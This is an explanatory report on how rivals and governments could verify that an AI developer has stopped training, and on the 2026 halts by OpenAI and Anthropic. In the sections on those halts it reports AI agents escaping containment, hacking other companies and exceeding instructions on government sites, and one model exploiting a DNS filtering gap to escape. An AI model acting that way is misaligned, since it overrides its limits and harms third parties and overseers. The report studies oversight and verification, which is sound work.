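# Verifying that a rival AI developer has stopped training, and the delay before the evidence arrives

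## What it means for a developer to have stopped

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would favour slower AI development if their competitors slowed too. According to the Forum's published transcript of their joint session, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would need coordination. Amodei expected powerful AI sooner than Hassabis did, but said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline. He said he could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

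On another panel that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) gives his full answer, in which he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards.

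Both men made their own restraint depend on somebody else's, so each would need a way to find out what the other had done. Anthropic put the condition in writing that June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Felstead also recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause its training runs for six months. No lab did, and he thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Developers did disclose training halts in 2026, so their rivals have to decide how far to trust such announcements.

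### Training, inference and the chips they share

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust until the models perform well. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns from very large amounts of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the weights are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do work. Compute is the processing power these processes use. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip.

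Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so mostly the same chips can do both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has studied how states might check each other's promises. Because the hardware is shared, other states need a way to verify anyone's claim that their chips only do inference, as MIRI's *Summary* of that work points out.

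Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which is itself inference. A developer that has stopped training will normally keep serving its customers, so its chips will probably stay busy even after an honest halt.

### What exactly has stopped

A halt means that a developer ceases a stated kind of training, and the evidence a rival needs depends heavily on what was stated.

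In the narrowest case, a developer shuts down a single training run after finding something alarming in the half-trained model. To confirm this, an outsider would want the run's own records, such as the last saved copy of the weights. Checking whether the chips are still in use would prove little, since the developer may have moved them to a different run the same day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a rule for individual models, under which a developer may neither train a model further nor deploy it at scale as long as its security risks can't be managed. A developer that broke the rule by continuing to train would end up with a stronger model whose training history looked suspicious, so an inspector enforcing this rule would examine models more than buildings.

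A developer can also stop only one stage of training, for instance by suspending reinforcement learning while pretraining continues. Verifying this requires evidence that distinguishes one kind of computation from another on the same machines. Knowing that a data centre is large or drawing power isn't enough to tell them apart.

If the developer says it has stopped all large runs, an outsider has to account for every big cluster the developer owns or rents, and someone has to define "large". Baker and colleagues use the term for runs that use thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. Any such threshold does not cover smaller runs. It also becomes outdated, because as chips and algorithms improve, a fixed amount of compute yields a more capable model and a breach becomes easier.

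Stopping the research behind training runs is a much bigger promise than stopping the runs, and much harder to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, divides the building of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Research can need very little compute. In one project the essay describes, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, that buys 9,000 chip-hours, while 2,000 chips running for two months use almost three million. A check designed to catch large training runs would miss a project like this, so evidence about research has to come mainly from staff and internal documents. A developer that halts its runs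 but continues its research will probably return to training with better methods than it had when it stopped.

A delayed start and a withheld release both look like a halt from outside. In a delayed start, no training was under way to stop, and the only trace is a plan for a run that did not begin. In a withheld release, the developer has finished training but keeps the model in-house. The public sees no new product, just as it would after a halt, but the developer may be using the model to speed up its own work. In July 2026, Semafor reported, Hassabis proposed that a US standards body should receive new models 30 days before launch, and that the leading labs might coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. Such early access would not by itself reveal a model that its developer had no plans to launch.

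A developer can also slow down without stopping. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Amodei argued in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower development so that safety research can catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In their mathematical model of two competing firms, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). A firm that paces along the safety threshold advances exactly as fast as safety does. A pacing developer is still training, so catching it in the middle of a run doesn't show whether it has slowed down. A rival has to estimate how fast it is advancing, which takes more data than finding out whether it is training.

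A claim that a developer has stopped should also say how long the halt will last. Anthropic's conditions, as Felstead quotes them, include "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier game-theory paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats stopping as irreversible, which keeps the mathematics manageable. Real halts are closer to their later paper, which assumes a firm can resume whenever it likes. A developer that stops still has its chips, staff and saved weights, so evidence that it had stopped in March is weak evidence that it was still stopped in June.

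### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One authentic log of a large training run in progress is enough for a rival to disprove a developer's claim that it has stopped all large runs. No comparable piece of evidence can prove the claim, because even if the rival finds a hundred data halls idle, the developer could be training in another.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can simply demonstrate an AI capability it has, but may struggle to produce credible evidence that it lacks one. Similarly, a government can convincingly explain what a given team does, but can hardly show that no other team exists.

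Verification has partial remedies. Inspectors ask for declarations, which replace a vague denial with a limited number of concrete claims about named sites, and they look separately for omissions. Compute is also finite, so every chip they account for is one fewer that could be doing something else. If a developer has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, at most 50,000 remain, though that is still far more than the "thousands" that make a run large. This bound also depends on an accurate figure for the total. Harack and colleagues note that secret chip production would make the bound misleading, although the money and skilled people a country puts into known production limit what it has left for secret production.

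The claim "we have stopped" means that no forbidden training is happening at the sites the developer has declared, and that none is happening at undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues divide the claim similarly, but by use rather than by site. They require that everything the developer declares comply with the rules, and that there be no large undeclared use anywhere. On their scheme, a secret run inside a known data centre counts as an undeclared use. Verifying a declared site therefore requires checking both that the reported jobs are genuine and permitted and that they account for everything the chips did.

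A chain of checks like this is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a secret run at a declared site 95 times in 100, but one at a hidden site only 30 times in 100, a sensible cheat would use the hidden site, and the overall chance of detection would be close to 30 in 100. Baker and colleagues qualify this rule of thumb in two ways. A cheat might spread small violations across both sites, or practical costs might push it towards the option more likely to be detected. Hidden data centres are expensive, so the second qualification seems likely to matter.

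### The confirmation lag and the breach lag

The observation lag is the time between an event inside a developer and a rival learning of it. For a real halt, this is the confirmation lag, the time until the rival has good evidence that the halt took place. For a broken promise, it is the breach lag, the time training can continue or restart before the rival finds out. Anthropic's June proposal for coordination addressed both. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported it, the proposal would let labs verify that rivals had actually stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor could use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

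An invented case shows the difference. Two developers, Alder and Birch, are level, and each is willing to stop if the other does.

- On 1 March Alder halts all its large runs and says so.
- On 30 April Birch at last has evidence it trusts, and halts the same day. The confirmation lag was 60 days, and Birch trained throughout it.
- On 29 June, after another 60 days, Alder has equally good evidence about Birch.
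- On 1 July Alder secretly restarts.
- On 29 September Birch finds out. The breach lag was 90 days.

The confirmation lag delayed Birch's matching halt, so Alder stood still while Birch moved ahead. Alder's uncertainty lasted longer than the 60 days, because it learned that Birch had also stopped only 120 days after its own halt. The breach lag let Alder cheat for 90 days, training while Birch remained stopped. If Alder had lied from the beginning, the breach lag would have started on 1 March, and any evidence that persuaded Birch in April would have been wrong.

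Confirming a halt can take more or less time than detecting a breach. Confirmation requires evidence of absence from many sites, but an honest developer has every reason to help. Detecting a breach takes only one good observation, but the developer is trying to avoid being observed. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever carries on while others pause "could inherit the lead".

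How long a breach lag is tolerable depends on what a cheating developer could do in that time. Nuclear inspectors face the same question with break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. Harack and colleagues point out that break-out time affects how often checks have to happen. A ninety-day lag would be a nuisance if a decisive lead in AI took two years to build, but far too long if it took two months. Both game-theory papers include such a delay in their models, and longer delays generally make restraint harder to sustain.

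### Who is waiting, and what they can see

A competing firm has the least access. It can read public statements, watch for releases, buy satellite pictures and listen to industry talk, but it has no right to enter a rival's data centre. In the United States, it also runs a legal risk if it arranges better access with the rival. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection might make a joint pause work. Felstead observes that the same features help to prove an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which a court may condemn without hearing any justification.

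The firm's government can do more. It can legislate for access to a halted developer on its own territory, and it can use satellites, human sources and cyber-espionage to monitor one abroad. Harack and colleagues do not think unilateral intelligence gathering is enough to verify compliance with rules on AI development, because it may reveal the size of a data centre and roughly what hardware is in it without showing what the hardware computes.

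A treaty partner gets whatever access it negotiates, which might include confidential declarations, inspections and monitoring devices attached to chips. Researchers in this field call this partner the Verifier and the party demonstrating its compliance the Prover. The Prover will bargain hard over each kind of access, since access that proves compliance can also expose trade or military secrets.

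These observers can't always share what they know. A government that learns of a breach from a spy may keep quiet, because disclosing the breach could reveal the source. So a firm's observation lag can be much longer than its own government's for the same event.

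## The training halts of 2026 and when outsiders learned of them

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic disclosed that they had stopped or postponed some training. Comparing the dates of the halts and the announcements gives a first measure of how long outsiders waited, but it is rough because both companies left out some dates.

### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* had reported Altman's statement that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Axios did not report which training had stopped or on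 what day.

In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On Friday 7 August OpenAI told Axios it could not rule out that a coming model named Astra would have "critical" cyber capabilities, a threshold in its own safety rules. It said it would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also quotes an unnamed White House official as saying that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The government therefore heard directly from the company, but the official confirmed only a message about the release date, which is weak evidence about training.

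OpenAI gave the fullest account on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were still paused until the company could move them to more secure environments. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting the largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

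OpenAI did not say in the post when the two weeks began or ended, but other reports narrow the dates. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), a later Associated Press story, places the halt in July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, and if Altman was talking about the same pause, it began between 21 and 30 July and ended between 4 and 13 August. In that case, the public had a vague report within nine days of the start, while the pause was still under way. A description precise enough to act on arrived 19 to 28 days after the start, at least five days after the pause had ended, so a rival that waited for it before stopping its own training would have been too late to match the pause.

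The hold on the largest run is harder to date because it was a delayed start and OpenAI did not publish the planned start date.

OpenAI's later activities also don't show when the hold ended. The company had launched Astra by 11 September, but it was already evaluating that model on 7 August, so the launch is poor evidence that the held run had started. On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a training environment, so some advanced work was going on at OpenAI, though not necessarily this run. On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models after a second halt, but that date also covers a whole category of work. From these events, a rival could only narrow the start of the largest run to a range of many weeks.

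### The September halt and the late news of its end

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model that escaped on 20 September had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address lookup system, and links the escape to OpenAI's second training pause. Kahn's Fortune article, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

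Reports differ on when this halt began. Condon places the decision hours after a separate disclosure on Friday 25 September, when OpenAI said it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. By that account, the halt lasted about six days and the public learned of it within a day. If training stopped on the day of the escape, the halt lasted 11 days and the public learned of it after five or six. Either way, outsiders learned of the halt while training was still stopped, which was not true of the details of the summer pause.

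The September halt also seems to have covered more. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it later spoke of resuming their internal use, which suggests that had stopped too. A rival would care about this because a developer that stops training can still advance quickly if it keeps using its best model for research.

OpenAI gave a condition for resuming but no date. Condon reports that OpenAI would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. These early guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Conditions like these depend on the developer's own judgement of its safeguards, so outsiders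 cannot predict when it will consider them met.

News of the restart came on 23 October. That day the company described its new offline training environments in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story about the announcement, gives 1 October as the day on which reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed. (The same story dates the escape to 2 September. This looks like a slip for the 20th, since Kahn, writing on 26 September, placed it on the previous weekend.)

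A rival that learned of the restart from this announcement learned of it 22 days late, twice the length of the halt even if the halt began on the earlier date. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had promised to wait for better safeguards but had not promised to give notice when it had them. Still, such a rival would have believed for three weeks that OpenAI had stopped while it was training, much as in a breach lag. Amodei wrote in November that frontier AI companies in the US are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, 22 days is about a quarter of it.

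### Anthropic's postponed pretraining

No public incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei said that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January". StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

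Amodei wrote that pretraining was "delayed", which fits better than "paused", the word in the LessWrong post's headline, because the run had not begun. Elsewhere in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

In the passage on the delay, Amodei gave months but not days. If the delay is exactly six weeks and ends in January, pretraining was due to start no earlier than 20 November, and the public learned of the missed start within ten days. If the delay is longer, the planned start could have been earlier and the lag up to 29 days. Anthropic made the decision to delay "recently", but no later than the day of the missed start. A rival therefore waited at least as long to learn of the decision as to learn of the missed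 start.

How much a postponement like this slows a developer is disputed. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the effect a little. The two claims are compatible, because Amodei is describing time lost on one run, while Lifland is estimating progress at a company whose research continues. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, objects that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. But if Lifland's figure is even roughly right, a rival with perfect proof of the six-week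 delay would have confirmed a slowdown of less than a week.

Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the postponement. He predicts that if the company kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period would be much harder for outsiders to observe than the postponement, because the finished model exists and the chips are running either way, and only the tasks that staff give the model change.

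### How staff, rivals and governments responded

By 30 July, amid the summer incidents, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", Axios reported. The signers urged Washington to support an international framework capable of slowing AI development. They wrote that no single lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped word the letter and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

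OpenAI's halts did not visibly lead to the reciprocal stopping that Hassabis and Amodei had discussed in January. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Siddiqui warned that agreement might be difficult.

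Anthropic responded publicly that month with a plan for pacing AI development, under which training would continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Hugging Face incident and how much AI now contributes to building its successors had convinced him that AI developers had to slow down. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded outside evaluators, whom he considered the key to making any such commitment verifiable. When Anthropic did postpone a run two months later, he cited the company's own standard of safety, which a developer can apply without knowing whether its rivals have stopped.

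President Donald Trump responded to the calls for restraint by telling reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports, because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. In the week of the September halt, he had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

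### What outsiders could confirm

The table sets out the disclosed dates. "Probably" marks a date inferred from several reports.

| Halt | What stopped | What kept running | Start | End | First public word | Lag in days | Confirmed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Other kinds of training, by implication | Not given; probably 21–30 July | Not given; probably 4–13 August | 30 July, vaguely (during); 18 August, in detail (after) | 0–9 for the vague report; 19–28 for the details | None reported |
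| OpenAI, Astra work | Workloads below the new security standard | Astra training and evaluations that met it | Not given; by 7 August | Not given; many still paused on 18 August | First week of August (during) | Unknown | A White House official, on the release delay only |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | The start of the run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Planned date not given | Not given on 18 August | 18 August (during) | Unknown | None reported |
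| OpenAI, September halt | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Less capable models, by implication | 20 or 25 September | 1 October; announced 23 October | 25–26 September (during) | 0–6 | None reported |
| Anthropic, postponement | The start of pretraining for the next model | Other research and development | November; day not given | January at the earliest | 30 November (during) | Up to 10 if the delay is exactly six weeks; otherwise up to 29 | None reported |

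The public learned of each of these halts through the developer's voluntary disclosure, not through satellite images, power readings or inspections.

Outsiders learned much more about the incidents that led to OpenAI's halts than about the halts themselves. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. The department and the Securities and Exchange Commission both answered questions about what the agents had done on their sites. KSL reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An escaped agent leaves traces on other people's computers that the owners can examine, whereas the traces of a halted training run are on the developer's own machines.

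Rivals could reasonably have guessed from the incidents that OpenAI might stop some training, but they could not have learned from them which training had stopped or for how long. The incidents also would not have helped rivals detect Anthropic's postponement.

The short lags in the table are weak grounds for optimism, because only disclosed halts can appear in it. If a developer stopped for two weeks in the spring without saying so, its rivals may still not know. Each lag also ends at the announcement, so a company that announced a halt but kept training would have the same sort of entry. For most of these halts, no public evidence yet confirms that training stopped.

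Short halts make the delay more serious. Of OpenAI's two completed halts, one lasted about two weeks and the other between six and 11 days. Evidence that takes a month to collect would have reached a rival after training had resumed, and the rival would have needed fresh evidence to learn that it had. OpenAI expects further pauses, so a rival might have to track a series of halts that each end before any outsider has confirmed them.

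Gaps in a developer's product releases do not reliably show that it has stopped training. A developer may go months without a new model because a training run went badly or a data centre opened late, and in either case it has some reason to describe the delay as caution. Its customers would see the same gap during a real halt. Outsiders could also mistake a real halt for continued training, because a developer can release a model during the halt that it finished earlier.

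How busy a developer's chips are can also mislead outsiders about whether it is training. In September, Siddiqui reports, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers' heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. An outsider might have mistaken that shortage for a sign of intensive training. Safety work also takes up capacity. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitored, and during the summer pause it was also testing its defences.

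## What can be seen from outside a known data centre

A rival or a government that wants to check a developer's announced halt without the developer's help can start with the data centres it already knows about. It can photograph them, estimate their electricity use, monitor the network lines that leave them, read permits and suppliers' records, and study the models that the developer later releases. These signals give a fair idea of how much computing the developer could do, but a much poorer idea of whether it is training.

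### Satellite and thermal images

A large AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research institute uses such pictures to estimate a data centre's IT power, the electricity that its computers can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and work out from product specifications how much heat each unit can remove. They multiply that figure by the number of units and divide by an allowance for other sources of heat. If they know or can guess which chips are inside, they can also estimate how many there are.

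Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts would usually have between about 71 and 140. Estimating chip capacity from power adds more uncertainty. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

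The bigger problem for anyone checking a halt is that counting cooling units measures a data centre's capacity rather than its use. The units stay on the roof when the chips are idle, so the count is the same the day after a halt as the day before.

Some details show activity. In one image of Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw what looked like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started running, though a foreign rival would struggle to fly a drone over a data centre every week. All of these signs show that the cooling is on, so they would reveal a halt only if the developer switched off enough chips for the cooling to slow or stop.

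Satellite images of a data centre are easy to get. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most land about every five days, but these are too coarse to show cooling fans. Sharper commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so a rival could afford to order them often.

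Public analysts look much less often than that. The July 2026 entry for one 17-megawatt site in Globaia's online data set, *datacenter buildout*, records no significant change since an image from August 2025, about 11 months earlier. One of the Horinger images dates from 18 August 2026, and Cottier and Bye published their analysis 86 days later, on 12 November. Both delays were longer than any completed halt that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. These were research projects with many sites to cover, and a government watching a handful of sites could probably reach a conclusion within days of getting an image.

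A picture also doesn't show who is using the chips. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and the terms for any one site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, for example, estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and marks Google DeepMind's use of it as "speculative". If a developer stopped training at a rented site, the owner might let another customer use the chips, and the site would look as busy as before.

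### Electricity, network traffic and construction records

An electricity meter measures actual use, which a halt is more likely to change, but outsiders can rarely read the meter. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) had to estimate the electricity use of 403 large US sites. The period it covers ended in April 2025, at least eight months before the paper's date. In November 2026, National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* still described basic information about data centres' energy use as largely lacking.

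A government can get better evidence on its own territory by requiring the utility to hand over frequent readings of a data centre's electricity use. Those readings may become less complete if more data centres use on-site power plants. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. Power from an on-site plant need not cross the public grid, so the grid operator may have no record of it.

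Network traffic could in principle help to distinguish training from inference, because the two move very different amounts of data. Sites that share a training run have to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights stored in two bytes each, one full uncompressed exchange is two terabytes, whereas a written answer to a user is a few kilobytes. Because of this difference, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that data links between groups of chips be restricted so that they can still carry text for users but are too slow for efficient training across groups.

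Network traffic is less useful as evidence when observed from outside the data centre. A training run that fits within one site keeps its heaviest traffic inside the building. A very large transfer between sites could also be a copy of a finished model or a set of training data, and encryption would leave an observer with little more than its volume and timing. The observer also needs access to the line, which in practice limits this signal to governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include monitoring power consumption as a way to find hidden sites, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence for that purpose.

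Permits, company filings and chip sales mostly reveal plans. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Sales figures help to estimate when hardware arrives, after allowing for a delay. Epoch AI assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its use, and Cottier and Bye assume four months for Huawei's chips. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years.

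Construction at a data centre does not show whether a developer has stopped training. A developer that stops training for six weeks has no reason to cancel a building it will need in two years, and building work can pause while training continues. When Microsoft stopped construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, Epoch AI concluded only that the site would probably take longer to finish. Companies' statements about their buildings also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists studied a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between announcements and what satellites could see.

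### How inference can mask a halt

Suppose a developer uses 100 megawatts of a 300-megawatt site for training, then stops. If it leaves the training chips idle, the site's power use drops by most of that 100 megawatts. If it instead uses most of those chips to answer customers, and they draw 80 megawatts, the drop is 20 megawatts, or about 7 per cent of the site's total. A change in the weather or a quiet week could have the same effect. Developers often have customer work waiting for chips, as OpenAI did in September.

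Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in step, often within seconds. If the run fails, power use drops across all of them at once. Inference consists of many separate requests that start and finish at different moments, so the variations between chips largely cancel out, and total power use tends to follow customers' daily activity. Reinforcement learning has features of both patterns.

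It is much less certain that an outsider could recognise these patterns in a whole site's electricity use. Several jobs may run at once, and their swings blend together. Sharp swings can also disturb the grid, so operators have an ordinary engineering reason to smooth them, for instance with batteries. A monthly total doesn't show the pattern at all, and cooling equipment responds too slowly for the pattern to appear in a satellite image.

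Scher and Thiergart think that classifying what chips are doing from measures such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer. They think it is more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples of each kind of work at that site that a remote observer doesn't have. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power signature as an open research problem, even for sensors installed inside a data centre. On this evidence, a rival should not expect power readings from outside to confirm that a busy site has switched from training to inference.

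A developer could give much clearer evidence by turning the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten include this as a fallback in their scheme for monitored sites. If other checks leave doubt, the operator powers down the hardware and inspectors continuously verify that it stays off. A building that looks cold from outside is strong evidence that nobody is training in it. But the developer would lose the income from serving customers on those chips, so few developers are likely to do this voluntarily for a short halt.

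If the chips stay on, an outsider most needs to know how much of the computing goes to training. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to publish how it allocates its compute, on the grounds that the world cannot currently see inside AI labs. That figure would help, but it would come from the developer, so a rival would have to trust either the company or the outside evaluators it plans to admit.

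### Model releases as a late signal

A released model proves that its developer trained it at some earlier time, but the release can come long after the training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, charts how well the company's models have done in pretraining since its early days. The last three points are internal models from August, September and November, none of which Anthropic had released, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The August model had therefore existed for at least three months without a release.

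A developer may also train a model and never release it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses an unreleased "Model 2" from Anthropic's August risk report. It scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. He suggests that a company might withhold such a model because it is specialised for internal work, because it is dangerous, or because releasing it could speed up competitors. In each case, outsiders would see the same gap in releases as if training had stopped.

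A real halt appears in this signal as a release that doesn't happen. Suppose a developer cancels a pretraining run on 1 March. If the run would have taken three more months, and later training and testing another three, the model was due on 1 September. A rival that allows one more month for ordinary delays would notice the gap on 1 October, seven months after the halt. If the developer had only postponed the run by six weeks, the model would arrive in mid-October, and the rival would have little reason to suspect more than a late project.

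The strength of a release doesn't show which stage of training produced it. Kaplan's chart tracks pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing that figure. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A developer could therefore stop pretraining as promised and still release better models.

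Scores are also becoming a less reliable measure of a new model's strength. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). A rival comparing two releases may struggle to tell whether progress has slowed.

### Errors in outside estimates of training compute

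Outsiders also estimate how much computing a model took to train, and Kaplan's article gives them a rare chance to check their figures. Radar Digital reports that, according to the article, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, including some that set performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the computing behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the total includes reinforcement learning.

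In that thread, Vladimir_Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his guess that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, about what 50,000 H100 chips could do in a training run. He now considers a figure four times lower, guessing that the company used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s and a more precise number format, in which each chip performs fewer operations per second. He also points out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more than 10^26 operations.

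These corrections make a halt look harder to see from outside. At 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips running for three months. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. A three-month run of this size would occupy about 4 per cent of the site, so stopping it would change the site's power use only slightly, even if all of those chips went idle.

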